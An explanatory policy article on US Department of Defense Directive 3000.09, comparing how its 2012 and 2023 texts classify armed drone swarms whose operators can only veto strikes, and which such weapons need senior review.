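# Drone swarms with a human veto under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

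## How a veto window works and how the directive sorts weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no help from a person. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers weapons such as homing missiles, guns that defend ships, and armed drone swarms, which are drones that coordinate and take orders as a group.

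Some drone swarms announce each engagement (an attack by a weapon on one target) to a human operator, then carry it out unless the operator cancels within a set time, called the veto window. Lawyers and ethicists argue over whether a person who can only say no is really in control of the weapon. The question also matters administratively, because a weapon's category under the directive helps determine which officials must approve it before the military develops or fields it.

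### One engagement, with a veto and with consent

In an invented case, a commander sends twelve armed drones to look for tanks along ten kilometers of a valley over the next forty minutes. An operator activates the swarm, and the drones divide the valley among themselves and start searching. Eleven minutes in, one drone's infrared camera picks up a warm object about the size of a vehicle. The onboard software compares the image with the vehicle types in its training data and labels the object a tank, with a confidence score above the threshold the designers set. A box appears on the operator's screen with the image, the map position, the label and a 20-second countdown.

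The only control that matters now is the operator's cancel button. If the operator presses it before the countdown ends, the drone breaks off and goes back to searching. Otherwise it dives on the vehicle. Nobody has to approve the strike, so it happens whether the operator studied the picture and agreed or was busy with another box. If jamming has cut the radio link, the operator may never have seen the announcement, but the drone will still attack unless its designers made it wait for a confirmed link.

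A consent scheme can use the same drones, the same software and nearly the same screen as a veto scheme, but no engagement goes ahead until the operator approves it. If the operator doesn't respond to an announcement, or the radio link is down, the drones don't attack the tank.

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018) places both designs on a five-level scale of human control. Noel Sharkey, who wrote it, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics. At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack, and at level 5, a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement. Consent is level 3, where the program selects a target and a human must approve it. The veto is level 4, where the human "has restricted time to veto". Sharkey considers both unacceptable. The objection to level 3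 is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it, which means that a human can approve a target without thinking hard about it. But if the operator freezes or is still unsure when time runs out, the attack does not happen at level 3, whereas it goes ahead at level 4.

The gap grows with the number of drones. If ten of the twelve report a target at the same moment and the operator needs ten seconds to check each picture, then under consent at most two attacks can begin in the first 20 seconds. The other eight drones have to wait, and their targets may drive away. Under a veto with a 20-second window, the operator checks two targets and the other eight attacks go ahead without review. The veto is both militarily attractive and worrying because the pace of the attack no longer depends on how fast one person can check pictures.

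The wording on an operator's screen can mislead about the choice the operator has. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes an invented scenario in which a drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operators receive an alert and a request to authorize a strike. With three seconds left for the best shot, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor rejected the strike. The drone attacks with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The request worked as a veto, because the drone attacked without waiting for an answer.

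*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the same problem with a hypothetical "Weapon B". A person helps frame the selection of targets at the start, the weapon selects the specific target, and the person then has very little time to override it. The paper leaves open whether a human controls such a weapon. According to the paper, the hard part is stating the conditions under which a person could actually use the override, and operators would also need guidance on when they should use it.

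### What a directive is and whom it binds

A Pentagon directive is an internal order. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority within the department, and generally only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may approve one. Deputy secretaries issued both versions of 3000.09, Ashton Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023. The 2026 instruction also limits most directives to 12 pages and excludes procedures from them. The 2023 text of 3000.09 is about twice that long and contains many procedures, but older directives remain valid.

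The "Department of War" in that title is the Department of Defense. Executive Order 14347, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), dates from September 5, 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) explains that the order made the older name a secondary title for use in correspondence, ceremonies and documents other than statutes. The two names now appear together, sometimes in one sentence.

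The directive binds the whole department: the Secretary's office, the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It covers design, testing, fielding and use in combat. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or unarmed platforms, so a swarm that only takes pictures falls outside it. It also does not bind the public or other government agencies. The department has to publish rules for them in the Code of Federal Regulations. The directive affects drone companies indirectly, through what the department may develop and buy.

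The directive is not a statute, and Congress does not have to approve changes to it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, told the Secretary to issue an updated version within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists two reporting requirements that Congress has imposed. A 2024 defense act requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, with reasons, and a 2026 act requires notice when the department waives the directive's requirements. Neither act prevents the department from changing the directive. The law of war binds US forces whatever the directive contains, and the directive repeats the duty to comply with it.

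### Three categories, one inside another

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Labeling a vehicle a tank is therefore not selection, because someone or something must still choose that tank for attack.

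A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once active, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as all tanks of one model. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, but the operator must decide which targets to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles also qualify if crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on.

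An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon malfunctions. The definition doesn't require an announcement, a countdown or a minimum time for operators to respond. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe Sharkey's level 4 in similarly broad terms, as a program that selects and engages targets under a supervisor who can override it and abort the attack. A veto window is one way to provide this supervision. If the window were too short for anyone to use, or the cancel signal could not reach the drone in time, the swarm would still be autonomous, but the case for calling it operator-supervised would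 be weak.

Under the directive's definitions, the swarm in the valley is semi-autonomous in the consent scheme, because the operator selects each tank by approving it. In the veto scheme the swarm is autonomous, because the software selects each tank and the operator can only undo the choice. It is also operator-supervised if the cancel button works in time.

The directive's glossary includes operator-supervised weapons in its definition of autonomous weapons because they "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". They are not a middle category between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) quotes the 2012 definitions, which had the same structure but used the word "human-supervised". **A veto does not change whether a weapon counts as autonomous.**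 If the operator had first picked out one particular tank formation and the drones attacked only those tanks, the swarm would be semi-autonomous with or without a cancel button.

Autonomous weapons need approval from three top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for certain supervised weapons in local defense. Purely semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. If a veto were enough to make a swarm semi-autonomous, a developer could avoid the review by adding a button and a timer.

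The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets alone, but it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by how its makers and users *intend* it to work. Many drones could therefore meet both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each attack, which is consent. On that account, the military runs a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The directive partly addresses this problem by exempting a weapon from the senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its developers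 intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A swarm that ships with both a consent mode and a veto mode does not qualify for this exemption if the software selects the targets in veto mode.

"On the loop" is not the directive's language. It comes from an informal vocabulary that journalists, academics and a fair number of officers use instead, and which matches the directive's categories only roughly:

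| Category in the 2023 directive | Who selects the target | Informal term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Human in the loop | "Fire and forget" guided missiles |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Human on the loop | Phalanx, a US Navy ship defense gun, in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without such supervision | The weapon | Human out of the loop | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radar emissions, in autonomous mode |

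The loop terms tend to obscure the fact that the directive classes supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. This describes a veto swarm well, but a reader could think that "on the loop" is an alternative to autonomy. Even the Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones.

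Officers have made a different mistake, reading the policy as requiring a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS article, replied that neither this directive nor any other department policy contains such a requirement. The error was serious because the policy allowed autonomy in the kind of defense Pelini worked on and exempted it from the senior review.

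Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, has confirmed that the directive omits the phrase on purpose. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues for dropping the loop terms altogether because they imply that a person watches every weapon all the way to its target, which is not true even of many ordinary guided missiles, and because they don't distinguish the operator at the screen from the commander who authorized the mission. Horowitz has a stake in the directive, but its text supports him on this point. A swarm with a human veto can meet some definitions of "on the loop" and still be an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review.

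The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop. The standard applies to all the directive's categories, so it covers both swarms that wait for human consent and swarms that attack unless a human vetoes.

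## The 2012 directive and its limits on supervised weapons

The directive that the Department of Defense issued on November 21, 2012 used two paragraphs to determine which weapons needed special approval. Paragraph 4.c listed uses of autonomy that could go through the Pentagon's ordinary procedures for developing and buying weapons. Paragraph 4.d required three senior officials to approve every other use. The human judgment standard applied to every weapon under the directive, including those that did not need special approval.

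In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, compares the two paragraphs to a green light and a yellow light. Semi-autonomous weapons got the green light for any kind of force against people or equipment. Human-supervised autonomous weapons got it only for local defense, and unsupervised ones only for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming an enemy radar. Developers of weapons with a green light still had to take them through the normal acquisition process and the testing that the directive required of all weapons with autonomous functions.

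A drone swarm that dives on tanks, subject to a human veto, is autonomous and uses lethal force. The rule for supervised weapons, paragraph 4.c.(2), was therefore the only part of paragraph 4.c that could have allowed it.

### What the local defense exemption covered

Under that rule, human-supervised weapons could select and engage targets, other than humans, "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". This had to be either "static defense" of a manned installation or "onboard defense" of a manned platform.

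A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more missiles, rockets or aircraft than a crew can deal with one at a time. The directive's glossary defines neither term, so these are the usual military meanings. A manned installation is a base with people on it, and a manned platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board. "Static" and "onboard" mean the weapon stays at the installation or on the platform it protects, and "intercept" means it shoots at an attack already under way.

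A story in *Army of None* helps show how narrow the exemption for supervised weapons was. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, sat in an Israeli tank while his hosts fired a rocket-propelled grenade a few meters to one side. The tank's Trophy system intercepted the grenade automatically. Kendall wondered about automating return fire at whoever had launched it, which might prevent a second shot. An American system like Trophy, with a crew able to switch it off, would fit the exemption as long as it only stopped grenades. Automatic return fire would not fit, because shooting at the launcher isn't interception and the target might well be a person.

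The directive names no weapons, but people involved in the policy have since given examples. *Army of None* uses Aegis, the air and missile defense system on US Navy ships, as its example of a supervised defensive weapon that the directive permits. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists Aegis beside Patriot, the Army's land-based air and missile defense system. In their supervised modes, these systems engage incoming threats that meet criteria people have programmed in advance.

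The directive covered Patriot's supervised mode and exempted it only from the senior review. Some early press coverage got this wrong, including Industrial Robot's *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), which reported that Patriot fell outside the directive because it still required human supervision.

### Why the drafters put the limits there

The directive's stated purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. It doesn't give reasons for the individual limits. The best evidence of those reasons is Scharre's later writing, some of which discusses the directive's text directly and some of which only describes a view of risk consistent with it.

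The simplest explanation for the exemption is that the drafters wrote down what the Pentagon was already doing. According to *Army of None*, the policy left developers free to use autonomy in ways "consistent with existing practices". Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons in service or in development. These countries used them very narrowly, to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, against objects and not people, and with operators watching in real time. The exemption matches that description almost point for point.

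There was no comparable record for offensive weapons. The drafting took 18 months and involved the Joint Staff, the acquisition office, the general counsel's office, the military services and the research community. Afterward, David Ochmanek, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told reporters that no current program would create an autonomous weapon and that the directive was "for once, out ahead of events". He must have been leaving aside weapons like Patriot, which in their supervised modes are autonomous under the directive's definition.

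The directive specifies "time-critical or saturation" attacks because of their speed. Scharre and Horowitz argue that in these attacks people could not physically approve each shot and still defend themselves. Kendall, an Army air defender in the Cold War, recalled that the Hawk missile system had an automatic mode. His side never used it, but he could imagine an attack so fast that they would have had to use it.

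Speed is also much of the appeal of an offensive veto swarm, but the exemption applied only when an enemy attack created the urgency. A commander who sends drones to look for tanks can usually choose when to start and how many drones to send, so the case for doing without human approval is weaker, even if some tanks get away.

Where a weapon operates limits how much damage it can do if it is faulty. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person manages to correct it. Damage potential grows with the delay before anyone can intervene, the speed of the attacks, the amount of ammunition and the weapon's range. A faulty gun fixed to a ship can hit only things near the ship, while a swarm with the same fault can do damage wherever it flies. Scharre adds that identical weapons are likely to share the same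 software flaw, so drones running the same targeting program are a poor check on one another.

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) explains that the 2012 directive used the word "manned" to keep supervised weapons in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. An Aegis system on a crewed destroyer therefore qualified for the exemption, but the same system on an uncrewed ship needed senior approval until the 2023 revision relaxed the rule. Physical access matters because a software fault or cyberattack can disable the cancel button, while an operator next to the machine can still override the hardware.

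The Patriot system's record partly supports this. Defense One (2015) recounts that Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing the pilots. The operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it shot down any more, but they did not prevent the first two losses. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that operators may be unable to step in before a wrong engagement but can stop the weapon from continuing. The supervision that qualified a weapon for the exemption was thus mainly a way to halt a malfunction, not a veto over each shot.

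The distinction behind the ban on selecting humans predates the 2012 directive. *US killer robot policy*, from ICRAC, the campaigning group that Noel Sharkey chaired, describes a 2003 meeting at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons because they assumed that robots could not tell civilians from combatants. John Canning, a Navy scientist, proposed getting around the objection by normally letting robots attack equipment by themselves, but not people. The 2012 exemption makes the same distinction. Scharre's 2016 paper gives a safety reason for it, which is that a weapon that hunts people is more dangerous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

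The rule applied to what the weapon selects as a target, regardless of who dies in the attack. Scharre and Horowitz count aircraft, which may have pilots inside, among the objects that these defenses attack. A tank likewise counts as equipment even with its crew inside.

### Why paragraph 4.d was not a ban

Many people have read the 2012 text as prohibiting offensive autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons in their *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Stop Killer Robots went further in *New US policy*, describing a requirement that a human always be "in-the-loop" for decisions to use lethal force. Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon also thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who then led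 Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be part of the decision to make a lethal attack on another human, and thought this was well within current policy.

Human Rights Watch's reading had some basis in the text. Paragraph 4.c.(2) says that supervised weapons "may be used" for local defense, and 4.c.(3) says that autonomous weapons "may be used" to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Taken alone, those sentences look like complete lists of what the Pentagon allowed, so the group treated paragraph 4.d as a waiver, an exception to a general prohibition.

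Under paragraph 4.c, weapons within the listed uses "will be considered for approval" under the ordinary acquisition rules, so the lists determine which procedure a weapon follows. Paragraph 4.d requires a senior review for weapons "outside the policies" in the lists. In 2012 the three reviewers were the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A separate waiver for urgent military need relaxes the requirements of that review. The word "offensive" doesn't appear in the directive.

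The directive's expiry date also contributed to the idea that it was a moratorium. The original text would lapse on November 21, 2022, unless the department reissued it, canceled it or certified it as current within five years. Human Rights Watch took this to mean that the restrictions would last ten years at most. But the clause cites the department's general instruction on how to issue directives, and a Pentagon spokesman told a writer for ICRAC that the ten-year limit was routine and the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". If the directive had expired, the requirement for extra approvals would have ended too, but an administrative update in May 2017 removed the expiry date.

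Officials have consistently said that the directive does not ban the development of autonomous weapons. Ochmanek said in 2012 that the rules were not meant to discourage anyone from developing one, although whoever tried would face "a rigorous review process". *Army of None* also states that the directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. When the department released the revised text in January 2023, Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon and was not a major policy change.

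All three men helped make the policy or spoke for it, so they might be expected to defend its flexibility. But ICRAC, which is hostile to the policy, reads the text the same way in its article. It objects that the directive barred weapons from targeting people or using kinetic force on their own, but let three officials approve exceptions. In ICRAC's view, this amounted to "full speed ahead" for killer robots.

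That description seems too strong for what happened next. Kendall, whose approval such a weapon would have needed, told Scharre that nothing had come close to triggering the review. CSIS reported in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to go through it. In practice, the years after 2012 looked much like the moratorium that Human Rights Watch described. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the directive. The technology may not have been ready, as Kendall and Ochmanek both suggested. Developers may have found the need for three senior signatures too daunting, or believed that the directive already ruled such weapons out. Horowitz thinks such misreadings have held back autonomous weapons through fear of bureaucratic constraints.

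### When the radio link fails

The 2012 directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons but set a condition for those on drones and other unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would attack only targets that "an authorized human operator" had already selected.

Suppose the twelve drones in the valley work under a consent scheme. The operator approves an attack on one tank, and a few seconds later jamming cuts the link. The drone diving on that tank is allowed to finish the attack. If another drone then finds a second tank, it must not attack, even if its software identifies the tank with high confidence. The clause didn't prescribe what the drone should do instead, so it could circle, keep searching or fly home.

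Without this condition, enemy jamming or a broken antenna could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The risk was realistic because some people in the field wanted drones to act alone when they lost contact with their operators. ICRAC's article cites T. K. Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, who argued in 2001 that links to remotely operated weapons would be vulnerable and that full autonomy would be needed as a fallback. Canning suggested "dial-a-level" autonomy, in which a robot would ordinarily ask a human what to do but could have authority to act alone in some circumstances. *Army of None* says that without such a fallback, a combat drone with strict limits on what it can do when jammed may have to give up a valuable military advantage just when the fighting is heaviest.

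The condition is a little harder to apply to a swarm, because the drones have links to each other as well as to the operator. An official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA told Scharre that it is much easier to jam a link over a thousand miles than one between two missiles flying a few hundred meters apart. The drones in the valley might therefore go on sharing pictures and dividing up targets after they lose contact with the operator. The 2012 text still required a human operator to have selected the target, and agreement among the drones would not meet that requirement.

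The clause did not forbid the fallback outright. A drone that waited for consent while the link was up but chose its own targets when the link went down lost its clearance and needed approval under 4.d. This is one reason 4.d covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous" weapons. ICRAC objects that the difference is small in practice, because a weapon that can already find, track and rank targets would need only a trivial modification, or perhaps a hack, to operate without its operator. The directive barred the heads of the combatant commands from allowing such modifications without senior approval, but this order did not make them technically impossible.

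The lost-communications clause, 4.c.(1), covered only semi-autonomous weapons, so it didn't require veto swarms to hold fire when the operator could no longer cancel an attack. But under the definition of a human-supervised weapon, operators had to be able to stop engagements even after a failure, and the Department of Defense glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A veto swarm that kept attacking through jamming would have trouble meeting that definition.

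### The veto swarm under the 2012 text

Suppose the swarm in the valley works by veto and is designed as well as possible. The link is reliable, the drones hold fire if it drops, and an alert operator has 20 seconds to cancel each attack. The swarm could then reasonably be called human-supervised. It also complies with the ban on selecting humans as targets, because it looks for tanks.

The swarm still fails the rest of paragraph 4.c.(2). The drones search ten kilometers of valley for tanks, which isn't local defense. They aren't intercepting an attack, and the tanks may be parked. They provide neither static defense of a base nor onboard defense of a crewed vehicle, and nobody is close enough to switch them off by hand.

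Even if the operator had ten minutes to veto an attack, an offensive swarm would not qualify for ordinary approval under the exemption in 4.c.(2). The exemption depended on what a weapon was for and where it was used, and had no test of how long an operator had to intervene. Patriot, a defensive weapon, qualified even though its operators might have no chance to stop a mistaken shot.

Requiring a human to consent to attacks would have made a much larger difference. Even on an offensive mission, such a swarm could have followed the ordinary procedures as long as it attacked no new targets after losing its communications link.

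A commander also could not avoid the limits by repurposing a weapon approved for defense. If the Army had bought a supervised drone swarm to protect a base from incoming missiles, the exemption would have covered only that use. Using the same drones to hunt tanks would have required specific approval under paragraph 4.d, even if the same operator could still cancel attacks.

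## What the 2023 revision changed

On January 25, 2023, the Pentagon replaced the 15-page 2012 directive with a 24-page version. The list of weapons exempt from senior review moved from paragraph 4.c to 1.2.d, and the rule requiring that review moved from 4.d to 1.2.c. Under both versions, weapons on the list go through ordinary procurement, and any other autonomous weapon needs senior review.

Under the 2012 text, an offensive swarm with a human veto needed that review however well the veto worked. Whether it still does depends on the new list and glossary, where some changes are only a word or two long. The table compares the published wording of the clauses that matter most for these swarms.

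| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name for supervised weapons | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Permitted targets in the local defense exemption | Anything except humans | Materiel targets |
| Position of the defensive weapon | At the crewed base or on the crewed platform it protects | May be elsewhere, as part of a networked defense |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if the weapon is operator-supervised and attacks only materiel |
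| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not attack targets that no operator has selected | No such clause |
| Semi-autonomous weapons with an autonomous mode | No explicit rule | Senior review, unless a defensive or non-lethal exemption applies |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a general class or type of target |
| Target selection | "Determination" that a target is to be engaged | "Identification" of a target for engagement |
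| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Operator's screen | Readily understandable | The same, for example by showing what the operator must do and what the system will do |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Human judgment standard | "Appropriate levels" | Unchanged |

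### From "human" to "operator"

The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", so human-supervised weapons became operator-supervised ones. Scharre (2023), who annotated the new text line by line, considers the core definition of an autonomous weapon unchanged. He sees no need to worry about "bots controlling bots", because the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon.

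The journal article *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) disputes this. It argues that a "person" in law can also be a company, as the US wiretapping statute defines the word, and that a company can make decisions through AI, so an AI might one day act as the operator. If that were right, the directive's main distinction would matter much less, because a swarm could wait for consent from a second computer program and still count as semi-autonomous.

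The directive offers little support for this reading. The 2012 glossary also defined an operator as "a person", so that word is not new. The 2023 text requires the military services to certify that operators have the training to exercise human judgment over the use of force, which would make little sense if an operator could be a company. The article objects that a human who merely switches on the deciding software might satisfy the judgment standard. That may be right, but the standard was just as vague in 2012. Still, keeping the word "human" would have been an easier way to avoid the argument.

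### What counts as selecting a target

The 2012 directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons to attack "specific target groups" that an operator had selected, but it didn't define the term. A developer could have argued that an operator who told a swarm to attack every T-72 tank in the valley had selected a group, and that the swarm was therefore semi-autonomous and didn't need the senior review.

The definition added in 2023 rules this out, because a type of target doesn't count as a group. Scharre considers the definition the most significant clarification in the revision, since the old term had caused considerable confusion about how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon could have.

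Some doubt remains about how cohesive a target group has to be. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If so, the software must identify those tanks, and the operator's original choice has much less influence over what the drones attack.

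The new definition of target selection is more directly relevant to the veto. The 2012 directive defined selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 revision defined it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Neither version defines what an operator's silence means, so the following interpretation is not official policy.

Suppose a drone reports a tank. The operator studies the picture, agrees that it shows a tank, and lets the 20 seconds run out. A determination is a decision, and the operator has arguably made one. Under the 2012 wording, a developer could claim that the operator selected the tank and expressed that choice by not pressing the veto button.

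Even so, the claim is weak. The drone would have attacked the same tank if the operator had been looking at another box, so the software had already set the attack to go ahead unless somebody objected. A weapon's category also cannot change from one attack to the next depending on how closely the operator is paying attention. Both texts class a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

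The word "identification" makes the developer's case harder to defend, because the drone has picked out the tank for attack before the announcement appears on the screen. An operator who does not veto the attack has at most checked the software's identification.

Under both the old and new wording, the operator selects targets in a consent scheme and the software selects them in a veto scheme. The new wording does create a small problem for consent schemes, because a critic could read selection as mere identification. A swarm that finds a tank and requests approval to attack would then have already selected it, and would therefore be autonomous. But selection means identification *for engagement*. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets, and a tank is only a potential target until the operator approves the attack. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon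 also still requires the operator to control the "decision to select" targets.

### Defense from a distance

The 2023 revision keeps the exemption for supervised weapons in local defense as paragraph 1.2.d.(2). The old text excluded "selecting humans as targets", while the new text covers "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Scharre sees no difference in substance, since both versions cover attacks on aircraft, vehicles and missiles but not on people.

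The larger change is that the 2023 text adds networked defense, in which the weapon can be in a different place from the people it protects. In 2012 it had to be with them, and they could shut it down by hand. A base could now put supervised interceptor drones on a hill several kilometers away and control them by radio, without the senior review.

Breaking Defense reported that under the new rule the weapon may still fire if the network goes down and nobody is on site. The directive contains no such permission. The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, and a remote weapon that kept firing after losing its only link would hardly count as one, because its operators could no longer stop it. But the exemption doesn't expressly require designers to make the weapon hold fire if the link fails, and there may no longer be anyone on site to shut it down.

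None of this helps the swarm in the valley, because the exemption is still limited to local defense.

### Attacks to protect the swarm's own drones

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) is new. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment. As Scharre points out, it omits the limits that apply to the defense of crewed ships and bases, with no mention of local defense, interception, or time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption for defending remotely piloted or autonomous vessels is therefore broader than the one for defending crewed ships.

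Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. Because an enemy could attack it, the Army could give it an autonomous cannon for self-defense without senior approval. If the dog then wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks as long as it didn't target humans. Breaking Defense noted that enemy tanks usually have crews inside, and Kallenborn saw "a lot of vagueness there".

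The directive doesn't define "vehicle", but the drones in a swarm presumably qualify, and so the same reasoning could apply in the valley. Suppose the operator has a working cancel button, and consider some attacks that the swarm might make to protect its own drones:

- An air-defense vehicle launches a missile at the swarm, and a drone intercepts the missile.
- The vehicle has fired once, and a drone dives on it before it can fire again.
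- The vehicle has switched on its radar but hasn't fired.
- A tank is parked under some trees. Its machine gun could hit a low-flying drone, but the crew hasn't noticed the swarm.
- The swarm flies ahead of some other drones and destroys every armed vehicle along their route.

Intercepting the missile is defense on any reading, and diving on the launcher probably is too. The 2012 exemption would not have covered the dive because it was limited to interception, but the 2023 paragraph has no such condition. If the launcher were a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile, the exemption would not apply, because the target would be a person. Whether attacking the radar counts as defense is less clear, because the directive doesn't state whether a threat has to be imminent. If "defending" includes attacking the parked tank or clearing the whole route, the exemption covers almost any attack on armed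 equipment.

One argument for the broad reading is that the drafters put narrow limits in the paragraph directly above and left them out of this one, presumably on purpose. But most armed vehicles pose some threat to a drone, so the broad reading would exempt nearly all supervised anti-tank swarms from the senior review. That would be a very large change to make without announcing it.

Whether the paragraph applies also depends on what the weapon is for. The commander in the valley sent the drones to find tanks, and they would attack even a tank that could not shoot at them. One reasonable test is whether the swarm would leave alone a target that posed no danger to the drones. The valley swarm fails that test, so it still needs the senior review. However, this test is an interpretation, and the directive contains no similar test.

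A swarm designed purely as an escort is a harder case. Suppose the twelve armed drones accompany two camera drones over the same valley and attack only vehicles that threaten them. This swarm could plausibly be exempt from the senior review. But if its software defines threats broadly, it may destroy much the same tanks as a swarm sent to hunt them.

The 2023 text requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to ensure that programs document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, both before formal development and before fielding. According to Scharre, the 2012 directive had no equivalent step requiring programs to consider whether a weapon needed review. A new working group can advise on doubtful cases. Even an exempt swarm must still undergo testing and a legal review and meet the human judgment standard.

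### Lost radio links and the operator's screen

In 2023 the Department of Defense dropped the clause that barred semi-autonomous drones from choosing their own targets when the radio link failed.

Under the new rule on semi-autonomous weapons with an autonomous mode, a drone that requires an operator's consent while the link is up but chooses its own targets when jammed still needs the senior review, unless another exemption covers it. The result for a deliberately designed fallback is therefore much the same as in 2012.

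The result may differ if the fallback is an accident, such as a software bug that makes a drone treat a dropped link as approval. That design would have broken the 2012 clause, which specifically covered what a weapon does when it loses contact. The 2023 text has no separate requirement for this. The drone keeps its exemption because nobody intended it to act autonomously, so only the general rules on failures and testing apply. Those rules require realistic testing against enemy countermeasures, which ought to include jamming.

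The old clause never applied to veto swarms. The nearest rule for them is one that covers all weapons under the directive. It requires a weapon to complete engagements within limits consistent with the commander's and operator's intent, or else to break off or get more input from an operator. The 2012 version listed only time as a limit, and the 2023 version added geographic area and other constraints. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

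The drones in the valley would have to stay within their limits of ten kilometers and forty minutes. Within those limits, the rule doesn't require them to hold fire when the operator can no longer cancel. If the commander meant the attack to continue through jamming, continuing is consistent with the commander's intentions. The swarm might then not qualify as operator-supervised, but that would affect only how it is classified, not whether it is allowed.

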